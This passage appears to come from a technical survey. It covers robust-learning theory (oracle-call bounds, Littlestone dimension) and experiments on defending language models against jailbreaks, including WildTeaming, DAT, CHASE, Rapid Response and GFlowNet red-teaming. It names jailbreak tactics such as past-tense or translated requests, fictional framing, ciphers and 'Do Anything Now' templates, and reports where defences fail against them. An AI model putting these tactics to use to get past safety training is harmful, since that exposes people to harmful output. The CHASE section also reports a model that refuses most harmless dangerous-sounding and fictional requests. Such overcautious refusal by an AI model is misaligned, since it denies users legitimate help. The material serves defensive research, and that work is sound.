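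The defender calls a perfect attack oracle by submitting a predictor and one labelled example. The oracle either returns an allowed version of the example that the predictor gets wrong, or confirms that none exists. A defender worried about several attack families can call a separate oracle for each.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The number of oracle calls depends on the class of predictors that training can choose from, such as all the settings of a network's weights. Theorists measure the size of a class in two ways.

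The VC dimension of a class of predictors is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a threshold on a line labels all points up to some position positive and all points beyond it negative. A single point can get either label, but no threshold labels the left of two points negative and the right one positive, so the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. Without an attacker, a class is learnable from random examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

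The Littlestone dimension applies when an opponent chooses the inputs. In each round the opponent names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. The only restriction is that at least one predictor in the class must agree with all the opponent's answers. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that the opponent can force on any learner. With eight thresholds, the opponent names a point that separates the lower four from the upper four. Whatever the learner predicts, four thresholds agree with the opposite answer. The opponent can split those four in the same way, and then the remaining two, forcing three mistakes in total. For $n$ thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is $\log_2 n$, rounded down.

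A learner can also keep its mistakes down to this number. Nick Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, from 1987, keeps every predictor that agrees with the answers so far. For a new input, it works out which predictors would remain under each possible label, and predicts the label whose remaining set has the larger Littlestone dimension. If the prediction is wrong, the dimension of the remaining set falls by at least one. A class is online learnable if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

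### From a limit on mistakes to a limit on attacks

A successful attack is a mistake on an input that an opponent chose. If some predictor in the class resists every allowed attack, it agrees with every corrected example that the oracle supplies. An online learner that makes at most $M$ mistakes on sequences of such examples therefore allows at most $M$ successful attacks.

For example, suppose a filter passes a program as harmless if it has at least one trusted feature. There are ten candidate features. Every harmless program has at least one that attackers can't fake, but the defender doesn't know which features those are. The filter starts by trusting all ten. Whenever the oracle returns a malicious program that gets through, the defender stops trusting every feature that program has. Each successful attack removes at least one trusted feature, so at most ten attacks can succeed.

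Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, turned this kind of limit into a training method. The defender submits the current predictor with one new example after another, and updates the online learner whenever the oracle returns an attack. Training stops when one predictor has withstood $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$ examples in a row. Here $\varepsilon$ is the robust risk that the defender will accept and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of ending up with a worse predictor. The number of oracle calls is at most

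$$\frac{2M}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

With $M=10$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, this comes to $400\times\ln 200$, or about 2,120 calls. The method needs at most the same number of labelled examples.

In this case, the learner stops once a predictor withstands 106 random examples in a row. A predictor with a robust risk above 5% has less than a 0.44% chance of doing so. The learner tests at most 11 predictors (the first one and ten updates), so the chance that any bad one passes is below 5%. Each test takes at most 106 calls, for a total of at most 1,166, so the published bound is looser than necessary.

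The bound doesn't depend on the number of allowed changes, which matters for text, where an attacker may have more than $10^{89}$ suffixes to choose from. The bound does require an online learner. Montasser and colleagues also proved that a defender who has only an ordinary training procedure, which returns some predictor that fits the data, can need as many oracle calls as there are allowed changes, even when the procedure chooses from a class of VC dimension 1.

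### CycleRobust

The simplest method in the 2021 paper, CycleRobust, goes through a fixed training set repeatedly:

1. Submit the current predictor to the oracle with each training example in turn.
2. When the oracle returns an attack, give the attacked input and its correct label to the online learner, and continue with the updated predictor.
3. If any attack succeeded during the pass, start another pass.
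4. Stop after a pass in which no attack succeeds.

This is close to online adversarial training, except that it uses a perfect oracle and a special learner. Every pass except the last includes at least one successful attack. If the Littlestone dimension is 10, there are at most 11 passes, and the final predictor resists every allowed attack on every training example.

It also has to resist attacks on new examples. Montasser and colleagues use the fact that the learner changes only after a mistake. The final predictor therefore depends on at most ten training examples, the ones on which attacks succeeded, and removing any of the others would leave it exactly the same. Those others serve as something close to a fresh test set. If $k$ is the Littlestone dimension and $m$ the number of training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

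$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h)\le\frac{2}{m-2k}\left(k\ln 4+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For $k=10$ and the same 5% targets, the defender needs 695 examples and at most 7,645 calls. CycleRobust's limit on labelled examples is lower than the 2020 method's, but its limit on oracle calls is higher. The limit on successful attacks is ten for both.

A more elaborate method, RLUA, runs CycleRobust on many small subsets of the data and combines the results by majority vote. The number of examples it needs depends on the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension (the same measure with inputs and predictors exchanged), not on the Littlestone dimension. But the number of calls grows exponentially. If both dimensions are 10, the exponent is on the order of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result is therefore mainly useful as a proof that few examples can be enough.

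These bounds all assume that some predictor in the class has zero robust risk. Without that assumption, another of their methods reaches at most twice the best achievable robust risk, plus $\varepsilon$. If the best predictor fails on 20% of inputs, the trained one may fail on a little over 40%. They can also match the best predictor to within $\varepsilon$, but this requires running CycleRobust on every subset of the training set, and a set of 695 examples has $2^{695}$ subsets.

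### The minimum number of calls

The lower bound also comes from thresholds. Suppose $d$ points lie on a line and the data consist of only two examples, the leftmost point labeled positive and the rightmost labeled negative. The attacker has a secret threshold, and can move the left example to any point up to it and the right example to any point beyond it. A predictor with any other threshold fails on at least one of the two examples, so its robust risk is at least 50%. The defender knows the data, so the secret threshold is the only thing it has to find.

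Montasser and colleagues proved that this takes at least $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(d-1)$ calls. With 1,025 points there are 1,024 possible thresholds, so at least 5 calls are needed. Binary search takes 10. In each call, the defender submits the middle threshold with the left example, and the reply rules out half of the candidates whether or not the attack succeeds. The number of calls needed is therefore of order $\log d$.

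On the whole real line there is always another threshold between any two, so the opponent can force mistakes forever. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite and no finite number of oracle calls is enough, even though the VC dimension is still 1. No finite number of calls is enough for any other class with infinite Littlestone dimension either, because every such class contains arbitrarily long sequences of thresholds. Since CycleRobust works whenever the Littlestone dimension is finite, a class is learnable with a perfect attack oracle for every attack space exactly when it is online learnable.

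This worst-case result is less discouraging than it sounds. A threshold stored as a 32-bit number has at most about 4.3 billion possible values, so binary search finds it in 32 calls. Linear classifiers on real-valued inputs also have infinite Littlestone dimension, but an earlier algorithm that Montasser and colleagues cite learns them with a perfect oracle for a broad range of attack spaces. The number of calls it needs depends on the numerical precision.

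When the Littlestone dimension is finite, the upper and lower bounds are far apart. The general lower bound grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dimension. For a dimension of one million, the lower bound is about two calls, while CycleRobust might make a million passes through the data. Montasser and colleagues left open whether every class needs a number of calls proportional to its dimension, as thresholds do.

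### Oracle calls and queries

An oracle call can't be counted as a single query, because a perfect oracle must find an attack whenever the allowed changes include one. A real search uses hundreds or thousands of queries per example and may still miss an attack that exists.

In the worked example, at most 10 of the 2,120 calls return an attack. The other 2,110 or more confirm that no attack exists. Replacing each of those with a failed search of 800 tries, the length that Chen and colleagues used to test their prompt-injection defence, would take about 1.7 million queries and still wouldn't rule out an attack. Montasser and colleagues accept that a perfect oracle is generally out of reach even for simple attack spaces.

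RLUA also needs an oracle that can attack artificial predictors. To make the oracle reveal new kinds of attack, RLUA submits predictors that label an input correctly only if the input resembles an attack already found. An attack search built for one type of network might not work on such predictors.

### Imperfect and changing attackers

Montasser and colleagues therefore also considered an imperfect oracle, which can be any attack search $\mathbb{A}$, including one that misses attacks or makes random choices. The aim is now a low success rate for that search:

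$$\text{err}_{\mathbb{A}}(h)=\Pr\left[h(\mathbb{A}(h,(x,y)))\neq y\right]$$

The method again keeps a predictor that has withstood enough attacks in a row, and the bound on calls has the same form as the 2020 bound, up to a constant. The bound assumes that some predictor in the class is never wrong on the attacks that $\mathbb{A}$ produces.

This guarantee is much narrower because it covers only future attacks by the same unchanging attacker. A defender who trains against an 800-try search gets no guarantee against 8,000 tries, or against an attacker model that learns from its failures, as PISmith does. Still, the guarantee is stronger than what ordinary adversarial training offered in 2021, when, as Montasser and colleagues point out, no one had proved that adversarially trained networks would resist even new runs of the attack used in training.

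The guarantee is stronger if the defender keeps learning after release. In this online model, attackers may change their methods at any time and may know the current predictor. After each successful attack, the defender receives the attack example with its correct label and updates the predictor before the next attack. The total number of successful attacks, over any length of time, is then at most the Littlestone dimension. This follows directly because every successful attack is a mistake by the online learner.

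The limit doesn't restrict when the attacks come or how much harm each does. With a dimension of 10, the tenth successful attack could come after years without one. The limit also holds only if the defender notices every success, which is easier for a misclassified file than for a stolen password. More clean data doesn't necessarily help. For $n$ thresholds, an attacker can force on the order of $\log n$ successes even if the defender knows the exact distribution of clean inputs.

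### What partial knowledge of the attack space adds

A defender often knows something about the attack space, for instance that the attacker will make small changes to pixels, but not how small. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) assume that the true attack space belongs to a known family. Some families are ordered, so that each attack space is at least as demanding as the one before it, as with balls of increasing radius around each input. For an ordered family, a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning. If some predictor also has zero robust risk, the defender doesn't need an oracle. Roughly, it is enough to find the largest attack space against which some predictor makes no errors on the training set.

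When no predictor is perfectly robust, ordinary examples are not enough for learning, but adding a perfect oracle makes it possible again. This also holds for a finite number of ordered families combined, so thresholds on the real line are learnable in this setting. For some less orderly families, Lechner and colleagues show that no learner can succeed even with a perfect oracle. Some of those cases become solvable if the predictor may decline to answer on altered inputs.

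The defender's search must also reach as far as the attacker's. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) considers an oracle that searches only within a given distance of each example. If the attacker can go further, then for many classes no number of calls gives a guarantee that holds for every data distribution. For these classes, an oracle that covers up to nine altered features would give no such guarantee against an attacker who can alter ten. Guarantees are possible when the distances are equal. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives a minimum number of calls for this type of oracle. The minimum grows in proportion to a restricted Littlestone dimension, in which the opponent may choose inputs only from a particular region. This makes it much closer to the upper bounds than the double-logarithmic bound from 2021.

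*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) closes the gap for a related problem, in which the defender knows the allowed changes but the attacker chooses the original inputs as well as the alterations. The best possible number of mistakes exactly equals a modified Littlestone dimension, in which each step of the game uses two inputs that the attacker could turn into the same altered input. If the attacker can't alter anything, this is the ordinary Littlestone dimension. If no predictor is perfectly robust, the learner makes about $\sqrt{LT}$ more mistakes over $T$ rounds than the best fixed predictor, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $L$ is the modified dimension. For $L=10$ and 10,000 rounds, that is about 316 extra mistakes. If the defender knows only that the set of allowed changes is one of a finite list, the bounds grow with the logarithm of the list's length.

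Other theorists use a more powerful oracle that takes a dataset and returns a predictor trained to be robust on it. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) gives a lower bound for this case too. It constructs classes for which the defender needs at least as many calls as the dual VC dimension, however much data is available. When the VC dimension is 10, the dual dimension in this construction is 2,047, so the defender would need at least 2,047 complete runs of robust training.

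### How many queries an attacker needs

Theory can also measure how hard it is to attack a finished model by querying it. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, give the attacker unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the task, the data distribution and the training method. The attacker doesn't know the training examples or the random choices made in training, and learns about the model only by asking for its label on chosen inputs. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a plan that sets a small change for each possible input. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can reliably cause at least half the errors that full knowledge of the model would allow.

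Their main theorem comes from counting. After $q$ yes-or-no answers, the attacker can have at most $2^q$ different plans. Let $p$ be the largest chance that any single fixed plan works on a randomly trained model. An attacker who wants to succeed with probability $1-\kappa$ then needs

$$q\ge\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{p}$$

If no plan works on more than one model in a million, an attacker needs at least 20 queries to succeed 90% of the time. Models are therefore harder to attack when the locations of their errors are hard to predict from the training method.

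The number of queries an attack needs depends heavily on the type of model. For points on two parallel lines, Głuch and Urbanke proved that attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, takes a number of queries at least proportional to the size of the training set, because its errors in one place reveal little about its errors elsewhere. For a linear classifier on the same task, two binary searches are enough, however large the training set. For a simple neural network that separates two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, they argue that an attack needs at least on the order of $d$ queries, but part of the argument rests on an unproved conjecture.

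Accuracy also helps if errors are spread evenly enough over the possible training runs, with each halving of the ordinary error rate adding about one query to the minimum an attacker needs. By Głuch and Urbanke's formula, a model that is wrong on one input in a million, but that a fully informed attacker could fool half the time, would be safe for only about 17 queries in the most favourable case, while real attackers use thousands. They also describe a defence that adds randomness to an existing classifier to make its errors less predictable, which at most doubles its ordinary error rate.

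These minimums don't apply to defenders who search for attacks on their own model, because they know its training set and the random choices made in training.

### Neural networks

The 2021 guarantees apply to neural networks only in principle. With real-valued weights and inputs, even a very small network can represent every threshold on a line, so its Littlestone dimension is infinite. Rounding makes the dimension finite, but the resulting limit is too large to be useful. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has at most $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ settings, which limits the dimension to 128 billion. With that number as $M$ and the same 5% targets, the 2020 bound is about 146 trillion oracle calls, even for a task with only two labels. By comparison, Chen and colleagues' training run attacked 19,157 examples. The true dimension may be much smaller than 128 billion, but a useful bound would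 require proving that.

The online learner is a second obstacle, because the Standard Optimal Algorithm would have to keep track of every network that agrees with the past answers, which no computer could do. Gradient training keeps only one network, but correcting one mistake can bring back an earlier one, so it has no comparable limit on the total number of mistakes.

The main bounds also assume that some network in the class resists every allowed attack. No network in the experiments comes close to this on hard tasks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified only 45.8% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, though a better one may exist. The theory's set-up may not even fit language models, because it requires the correct label to stay the same under every allowed change, and rewording a request can change the right answer.

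The argument behind the stopping rule requires none of these assumptions if a defender applies it to one finished model. If a fixed attack search had a success rate of 5% or more, it would have less than a 5% chance of failing on 59 fresh examples in a row, whatever the model and however it was trained. Ruling out a success rate of 1% or more with the same confidence takes 299 failures in a row, or about 239,000 queries at 800 per example. The result holds only for that search and for examples from the same source.

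## How much of the attack space a finite set covers

A defender who has paid for a few thousand attack examples needs to know how much of the danger they represent. Their share of all possible attacks is not a useful measure, because there are more than $10^{89}$ possible 20-token suffixes, and even a billion examples would be a negligible fraction of them.

Many attack strings work for the same reason, so fixing one weakness can make a model resistant to a vast number of them at once. But a large training set can still miss a kind of attack. R2D2 was trained on thousands of prompts, which did not protect it against attacks phrased as polite requests.

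### Coverage by count, by probability and in the worst case

Suppose a defender sorts all attacks into $K$ families, each of which exploits one weakness. Let $p_k$ be the probability that an attack from some source, such as the users of a chatbot, belongs to family $k$, and let $S$ be the set of families with at least one training example. Coverage by count is the share of families in $S$, or $|S|/K$. Coverage by probability is $\sum_{k\in S}p_k$, the chance that the next attack from the same source belongs to a family in $S$. Statisticians call the remainder the missing mass. After $n$ random draws its expected value is

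$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(1-p_k)^n$$

Worst-case coverage depends only on the attack family that the training set represents worst. If one usable family is missing and training on the others doesn't protect against it, an attacker who knows this can succeed every time. When attacks don't fall into clear families, the defender can measure the distance from each possible attack to the nearest training example. The average distance corresponds to coverage by probability, and the largest distance to the worst case.

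An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose there are 10 common attack families with a probability of 9% each, and 100 rare ones with a probability of 0.1% each. The table gives expected values after different numbers of random draws.

| Random draws | Probability of families not yet seen | Rare families not yet seen |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 9.0% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 3.7% | 37 |
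| 3,000 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 7,600 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

After 100 draws, the training set almost certainly includes all 10 common families and about 10 of the rare ones. These are only 18% of all families but account for 91% of the probability, so someone who picks attacks at random will use an unseen family about one time in eleven. A determined attacker can choose any of the 90 missing families. A defender who wants a 95% chance of seeing every family needs about 7,600 draws. At 240 tries per example, as in SecPO, that would take 1.8 million queries, compared with 24,000 for the first 100 examples.

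The defender can estimate the missing mass without knowing how many families exist by dividing the number of families that have appeared exactly once by the number of draws. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. In the example, about 9 families appear exactly once in 100 draws, which gives the correct answer of 9%. The estimate applies only to future attacks from the same source, and it doesn't show how many families make up the missing 9%.

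### Real jailbreak tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) gives some idea of how many rare tactics exist. The researchers collected 16,854 jailbreak prompts that people had sent to chatbots and used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each, such as putting a disclaimer before the harmful part or hiding it in a joke. They found 105,438 uses of tactics, which they grouped into 5,688 clusters.

The prompts came from two collections, with 2,526 clusters in one and 3,903 in the other. If the combined count uses the same clusters as the separate counts, only about 741 appeared in both. About 70% of the clusters in the first collection were missing from the second, even though the second contained almost 9,000 prompts. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two samples by multiplying the sample sizes and dividing by the overlap. The same method gives about 13,300 clusters, more than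 twice as many as the researchers found. The true number could be higher, because common tactics are more likely to appear in both collections. It could also be lower, because automatic clustering may split one tactic into several clusters.

The researchers then made 82,728 harmful training prompts by applying two to seven tactics at a time to plain requests. If every cluster and every number of tactics was equally likely to be chosen, each cluster would appear about 65 times. But there are 16 million possible pairs of clusters, and the training set contains less than 5% of them. This poor coverage of pairs is a problem only if a model that resists two tactics separately gives in when an attacker combines them.

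### Too few kinds of prompt, or too weak a search

Models that resist elaborate attack strings sometimes answer the same request when a user puts it in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, explain this by separating two errors in training. They take the worst-case loss from the min-max objective and average it over natural language instead of a training set:

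$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of prompts $x$ paired with harmful replies $y$ in natural language, and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes $\delta$ to a prompt. The defender's fixed list may contain too few kinds of prompts, or the search for $\delta$ may be too weak to find the worst change to each one. Hu and colleagues think researchers have worked hard on the search but neglected the list.

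Robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for a simple case where the two classes are overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. A single labelled example can be enough to classify new points with 99% accuracy, but if an attacker can shift every coordinate slightly, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$. This result concerns the number of examples of one simple kind, and in natural language the number of different kinds is a separate problem.

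Hu and colleagues add prompts to the list using a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing words anywhere in a text, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. They give it a harmful reply, and it fills in a prompt that could have led to that reply. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, sent them to the victim model, and kept the 16 that a judge model scored as most effective. The resulting 1,600 examples took 100,000 queries, or about 63 each. They call the whole method distributional adversarial training (DAT). During training, DAT also runs the embedding attack from CAT on each prompt, which requires access to the model's weights.

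### The 2Mε bound

Hu and colleagues also prove that a good enough generator can stand in for natural language. Let $p(x\mid y)$ be the distribution of prompts that the generator produces for a harmful reply $y$. They measure its error by total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of prompts. The proof makes two assumptions. The loss after the worst change must always lie between $-M$ and $M$, and the generator's average error must be at most $\varepsilon$:

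$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\mathrm{TV}\bigl(q(\cdot\mid y),\,p(\cdot\mid y)\bigr)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

If $\mathcal{R}_{\text{gen}}$ is the average loss on the generator's prompts, then

$$\left|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{gen}}(\theta)\right|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

For a single reply, the averages of a quantity between $-M$ and $M$ under the two distributions differ by at most $2M$ times the distributions' total variation distance. Averaging over all replies proves the bound.

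The invented attack families show that the bound limits the average loss but not the worst-case loss. Suppose a generator produces the 10 common families equally often and never produces a rare one. The rare families make up 10% of real attacks, so $\varepsilon=0.1$. Let the loss be 1 when an attack succeeds and $-1$ when it fails, so $M=1$. A model that resists every common family and no rare one has an average loss of $-1$ on the generator's prompts and $-0.8$ on real attacks. This gap of 0.2 is the largest the bound allows, but an attacker who uses only the rare families succeeds every time.

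Nobody can calculate $\varepsilon$, because nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts. The training procedure also departs from the theorem. The bound applies to the generator's whole output, but DAT trains only on the 16 most effective prompts out of every 1,000, a deliberately unrepresentative sample. The evidence for DAT therefore has to come from its experiments.

### Results with generated prompts

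The table gives attack success rates in per cent for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on 100 harmful behaviours. "Random changes" means 1,000 scrambled versions of each request, and "direct" means 1,000 replies to the unaltered request. "Any attack" is the share of behaviours for which at least one of the five attacks worked. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that sound dangerous.

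| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Direct | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

The rows for CAT and for training on diffusion prompts alone support the idea of two separate errors. CAT searches thoroughly around a limited set of requests, and it stopped the random changes but not the diffusion prompts. Training on diffusion prompts without an embedding attack had nearly the opposite result. DAT combines the two methods. At least one attack succeeded against it on 36% of behaviours, compared with 77% for MixAT. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the figures were 18% and 75%.

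However, the attack that decides this comparison uses 1,024 diffusion prompts made with the same kind of generator as DAT's training data, and by the same method of filling in a prompt before a harmful reply. Adding up the separate success rates of the other four attacks shows that together they broke MixAT on at most 10% of behaviours and DAT on at most 18%, so MixAT might look slightly better without the diffusion attack. The diffusion attack is still a serious test, because its prompts transferred between models much better than those of GCG or random changes. But DAT trains on prompts made this way and MixAT does not, so the results don't show that DAT covers more of the attack space in general.

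The experiments that vary the training prompts are more informative, because all their models were trained on prompts from the same method. The diffusion attack succeeded 54% of the time when training used one prompt per behaviour and 22% of the time when it used 16. The additional prompts may require no more queries, since the defender can take them from the same 1,000 candidates.

The choice of which 16 prompts to keep matters even more. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, and compared them when both were equally willing to answer harmless requests. The model trained on effective prompts resisted the diffusion attack 78% of the time and the other model 39%, although by count the two sets cover the same amount. A model trained on just one effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46% of the time, which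 was still better than training on 16 ineffective ones. A third model trained on 16 random prompts would have shown whether the benefit comes from imitating the generator's full distribution, as the theorem suggests, or from concentrating on the prompts that work.

### CHASE and the swap of training attacks

If a training set covers too few kinds of attack, replacing it with a broader one should improve protection even when everything else stays the same. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, ran such a comparison. They trained an attacker model with 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and gave it no examples of jailbreaks. Its instructions asked only for a rewording that kept the original intent. The reward was

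$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}}$$

where $S_{\text{bypass}}$ measures how specific and convincing the victim's harmful reply is, and is zero if the victim refuses. $I_{\text{intent}}$ measures how well the reply serves the original request. Multiplying them stops the attacker from earning a reward with a harmless question that the victim is happy to answer. With eight rewordings for each of 1,000 requests, the attacker's training took about 8,000 replies from the victim, far fewer than the 4.6 million in the SecPO run.

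The defender, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 of the attacker's successful rewordings. It learned first by reinforcement learning and then by copying its own best refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. For the comparison, Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated the procedure with stored PAIR prompts in place of the rewordings.

Each reply received a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, with 0 for a refusal. The table shows these scores averaged over two sets of 100 requests.

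| Attack in the test | Before training | Trained on PAIR prompts | Trained on CHASE rewordings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Training on CHASE rewordings reduced the mean score by 43.2%, and training on stored PAIR prompts reduced it by 28.6%. The second figure is higher because the mean includes PAIR, the attack that produced those prompts. Without PAIR, the reductions are 51% for CHASE rewordings and 9% for PAIR prompts. A defender who expected only PAIR attacks would still do much better to train on PAIR prompts.

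PAIR prompts gave surprisingly little protection against TAP, given that training on TAP's prompts had greatly improved Li and colleagues' filter against PAIR. The difference may come from the models or from the stored prompts, which could all be similar. Markasserithodi and colleagues don't say how many PAIR prompts they used or how varied they were, and they don't measure the variety of the CHASE rewordings. Their experiment shows that the source of the attacks matters a great deal. Greater variety is the most likely reason, but the experiment doesn't confirm it.

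After CHASE, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Guarani became a more effective attack on one of the two request sets, with the harm score rising from 0.040 to 0.115. That is still low, but the training evidently didn't carry over to other languages. CHASE also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored out of 10, from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in subjects that need reasoning.

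In one test, the trained model answered all 100 everyday requests, but these came from the same collection as its helpful training examples. It answered only 44% of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and only 8% of those set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this by arguing that most jailbreaks use fictional settings. Refusing such requests is reasonable for some products, but it also offers a simpler explanation of the good results against TAP, AutoDAN and PAP, since a model that refuses nearly all dangerous-sounding fiction will resist many unrelated attacks. The paper doesn't give these refusal rates for the model trained on PAIR prompts, so readers can't tell how much of CHASE's advantage comes from greater caution.

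### More examples of known tactics

Once defenders have seen a tactic, they can easily make more examples of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested six jailbreak strategies against chatbots protected by an input filter. They took one successful example of each strategy, had a language model write 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests, and retrained the filter on them. The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6%.

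They also tested altered versions of each strategy. For instance, the filter had trained on requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher or in numeric character codes, and was tested on requests in Morse code. Success rates for the altered versions fell by 93.6%. Adding more imitations helped a lot, so the number of examples within a family does matter. But imitation only adds examples to families that the defender has already seen, so the 90 missing families in the invented example stay missing until somebody finds an attack from each of them.

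*WildTeaming at Scale* reports that adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 ordinary ones made a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters much safer. The model needed up to 60,000 safety examples to respond satisfactorily more than 95% of the time, counting both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

A separate set of runs varied the types of training data. The full safety set contained harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The table gives percentages. Its third column shows results on new jailbreaks made with the same pool of tactics as the training data, and its fourth shows results on "Do Anything Now" templates, which people wrote and shared online.

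| Safety data | Plain harmful requests succeed | New jailbreaks from the same tactics succeed | "Do Anything Now" templates succeed | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style prompts, harmful and harmless | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Harmful prompts of both styles | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
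| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

A model trained only on plain harmful requests still complied with most of the new jailbreaks. A model trained only on jailbreak-style prompts answered a fifth of the plain harmful requests, which take no skill to write. A defender who devotes the whole budget to sophisticated attacks can therefore remain vulnerable to the simplest ones.

When trained without the harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, and it also resisted the "Do Anything Now" templates less well. It had probably learned to recognise the style of its training prompts instead of the harm in them. The 1.7% success rate for new jailbreaks is weak evidence of how well the model resists unfamiliar tactics, because the test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts. The 14.0% success rate for the templates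 is better evidence.

### Sets of equal size and different variety

Several research groups have compared training sets of the same size to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) generated 1,024 prompts with each of six methods and trained a separate copy of a 2-billion-parameter model to refuse each set.

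In their own method, Lee and colleagues trained the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet). Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes an attacker towards whichever prompt earns the highest reward, so the attacker tends to repeat itself. A GFlowNet learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which keeps many good prompts in use. They then trained a fresh attacker on all the successful prompts the GFlowNet had found.

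The model that learned from this varied set was the most resistant to attacks from the other reinforcement-learning methods, while the models trained on the other sets remained vulnerable to the varied attacks. The clearest contrast is with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Its prompts worked 98% of the time on the original model, compared with 85% for the varied set, but they were almost identical, so its 1,024 examples were in effect one example. Some of the other sets failed because few or none of their prompts worked.

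Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that a GFlowNet can also concentrate on a few easy targets. To make it find others, they retrained the victim model against the attacks found so far and restarted the attacker. They again took 1,024 prompts from each method. The new method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on the original GFlowNet's prompts, while the original's attacks succeeded only 0.07% of the time against a model trained on the new method's prompts.

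The varied prompts also helped protect models that were not used to find them. Yun and colleagues collected prompts by attacking a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then used them to train one with 70 billion. The larger model resisted 99.3% of attacks from all the methods they compared, against 70.5% when trained on the original GFlowNet's prompts. A defender can therefore use a small model to find attacks for training a larger one, at least for the direct harmful requests in these experiments. The results somewhat favour the new method because the test included its own attacks.

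### Embedding diversity as a measure of coverage

All these researchers measure variety, usually with sentence embeddings. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings are close together. The researchers then average the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) over pairs of prompts, or group nearby prompts into clusters and count the clusters. Dyrmishi and colleagues used the same general type of measure, a dispersion score, to compare text attacks that take little compute with realistic ones.

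A set of prompts can have a high average distance even if none of them work. One method Lee and colleagues tested gives the attacker an extra reward for novelty. Against a Llama 2 model, its prompts had an average distance of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the GFlowNet, but none worked. Random text would probably have a high average distance too.

Yun and colleagues found a similar problem with prompts that did work. The GFlowNet's prompts had a fairly high average distance, but many asked, in different words, how to find somebody's home address. They therefore proposed sorting prompts into predefined categories of harm, such as violence or privacy, and measuring the chance that two random prompts fall into different categories. This detects the repetition, but it measures what the attacker asks for, while jailbreaks depend mostly on how the attacker asks. A set could cover every category with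 the same trick. The measure also hardly changes when a rare category disappears, so it is a poor guide to the worst case.

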